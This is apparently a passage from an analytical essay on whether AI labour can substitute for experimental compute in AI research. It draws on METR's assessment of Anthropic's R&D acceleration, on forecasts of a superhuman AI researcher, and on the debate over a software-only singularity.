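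The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories shifted their spending towards compute over the same period. That shift implies that compute was replacing researchers if it is priced by the calculation, since it was getting cheaper, but if it is priced by the experiment, laboratories spent a larger share on it even as it got more expensive, so they evidently couldn't do without it.

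The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each one laboratory in one year, and no figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second estimate in particular, because a regression that controls for training compute then has no independent variation in research compute to use. The estimate then depends on changes in headcount, which includes operations and product staff. A later estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong share wouldn't matter if the true share were constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it was.

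Which of the two descriptions fits better depends on how well results scale from small models to large ones. If results from a run a thousandth the size of the largest model carry over reliably, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor and treat it as fixed, in which case it doesn't affect σ. But laboratories can raise it by tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one, or by reproducing a large model's instabilities in a small one. AI researchers that got steadily better at this would in effect be increasing the compute available for experiments.

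### What 2026 added

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive and avoids estimating σ. It examines how much a one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises the productivity of AI research. If each point added at least 15 per cent, acceleration would sustain itself without more compute or people. A rough calculation from engineers' reports gives about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising.

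Other models assume an answer to this question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out experimental compute, though it acknowledges that this could be a bottleneck. Neither result can be evidence about how well labour and compute substitute for each other.

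The best new measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

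The estimate is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

Even so, a doubling of progress would mean a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards in steps:

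1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through training compute. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Algorithms improve through labour and experiments. If these matter equally, in the Cobb-Douglas form, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
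3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more still. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that doubling overall research and development would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. His figure is lower than Cotra's partly because he was asking only about the research itself, not capability growth, to which training compute also contributes.

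The staff's own figure gives a rough check on how well labour substitutes for compute. If γ = ½ and compute stays fixed, twelve times the labour gives 5.0 times the research effort under easy substitution, 3.5 times under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8 times under poor substitution. Cotra's requirement of two to three times falls between the last two results. This is some evidence against the extreme version of the compute bottleneck, but people are bad at judging their own productivity, and the weight γ = ½ is an assumption.

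A better objection is that Anthropic's experimental compute also grew. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise fourfold, progress rises fourfold, and labour accounts for only 55 per cent of that rise on a log scale. Counting the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

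Whether AI did most of the work alone or needed matching experiments affects the forecast more than the history. If it did most of the work alone, the speed-up should continue when chip purchases slow down. Otherwise, the speed-up will slow too.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project treated METR's report as the most important single piece of evidence for a large revision of its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

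They take METR's estimates to imply that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Several methods give similar dates. Extending the recent rise in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its older model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

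The methods give similar results partly because they use the same evidence. Most extend trends from Anthropic over a period when its compute was probably growing too, so none of them shows what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't firmly establish why their earlier model was wrong, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the corrected version.

Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica reports the same finding for the next year. This is some evidence against a bottleneck, because METR had access that outsiders lack. But a laboratory that expanded its chips along with its AI labour wouldn't run into a compute bottleneck, even if AI labour were a poor substitute for compute.

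Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2022 study of progress in computer vision, expects full automation to take longer. His median date was 2040 in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He said their main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data more and more efficiently, with each gain leading to further gains through many orders of magnitude. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent.

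Neither number reflects high confidence. Erdil argued that the evidence doesn't support high credence, and a one-in-five chance is still a real possibility. Most of the gap between the 2040 median and the AI Futures Project's 2027 date comes from different weights on a single mechanism.

Sutskever's position complicates this argument. In November 2025 he told Patel that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people, who learn from a tiny fraction of the data yet know what they learn more deeply. If he is right, the field is missing an idea. He also thinks researchers can prove an idea without the largest computer, and Barnett's catalogue of innovations partly supports this.

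The second claim supports Kokotajlo's view more than Erdil's. If good ideas take little computing power to prove, a fixed pool of chips does little to hold back a large number of capable AI researchers. They would be limited by their ability to come up with the ideas. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research is automated. This assumes that systems with a weakness can discover how to fix it. That is possible, since the people who fixed deep networks didn't need to be deep networks themselves, but no measurement of current research speed tests the assumption.

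### Does success in mathematics carry over?

At the beginning of 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from school competitions, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

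The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI systems were starting to automate proof but showed little sign of asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding and often value a proof for the theory it suggests, whereas AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain it. Most fixes for deep networks were recipes of this kind. Normalisation, for example, worked for years while researchers argued about why.

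He also argues that much AI research consists of combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which current systems do very well. For example, a friend of his argues that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because researchers already knew that attention could process long sequences in parallel. A system that tried every such combination might well have found it sooner, along with the variance rule for starting weights.

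A computer can check a finished mathematical proof step by step, usually with far less work than it took to find, but researchers have to run a training recipe to test it. How large the run must be depends on the method. Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 recipes. Testing each with 10²¹ FLOP would take 10²⁴ FLOP in total, about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. If each test needed 1 per cent of Grok 4's training compute, the tests together would take ten times as much compute as training Grok 4.

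Some ideas can be tested in small experiments, while others need large ones. LSTM and well-scaled starting weights proved useful in tiny experiments. But the instability in hyper-connections appeared only in a model with 27 billion parameters, and MiniMax's hybrid attention passed its small tests and then disappointed at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, so a small enough test would have missed it. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a theorem that passes a proof checker holds for large numbers as well as small ones.

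*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI should help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Progress might then come in a spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training would then need 50.5% of the original compute, making it just under twice as efficient, and further work on the same process could not raise the gain past 2 times. The speed-up continues only if AI also learns to improve the other process.

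So the mathematical results are good evidence that AI can search a large space of known ideas, and weaker evidence that it can do so when each attempt requires a training run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his long-held view that current systems' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness, and says it would be naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

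### Observations that would tell the sides apart

The clearest evidence that ideas are the scarce input would be several cases in a year of a laboratory with little compute finding a method that still works when one with more compute scales it up. Epoch AI lists three ways laboratories with little compute can compete: inventing better algorithms or data, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Only the first could take them past the leaders, and only it would count as evidence here. A small laboratory that caught up by training on a rival's output would have relied on the rival's compute.

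A slowdown in chip purchases would be nearly as informative. Leading laboratories have been increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown, partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more closely on total production, which would have to accelerate even though annual spending is already close to a trillion dollars. If algorithms kept improving at the new pace while experimental compute grew more slowly, AI labour would be replacing chips. If algorithmic progress slowed too, Tadepalli's account would look right.

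Laboratories could provide better evidence now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI assistants, how each part has changed, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Whitfill and Wu could then replace their assumed one-third with actual figures. A company could also give comparable teams the same AI tools but different experiment budgets for a few months to measure substitution directly. Publication seems unlikely, given how much Anthropic redacted.

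Small public contests offer partial evidence. METR looked for signs of AI's contribution to research in NanoGPT, a project in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The entries are public and use modest compute. But a contest of that size mostly rewards methods that small runs can test, so AI could do very well at it even if the need for expensive experiments still limited the leading laboratories.

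The forecast dates will be less useful than they appear. By the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have come true or failed, while Erdil's median date will still be thirteen years away. If AI researchers of that quality arrive on time at a company that has been buying chips as fast as it can, we still won't know whether they could have managed with fewer chips.
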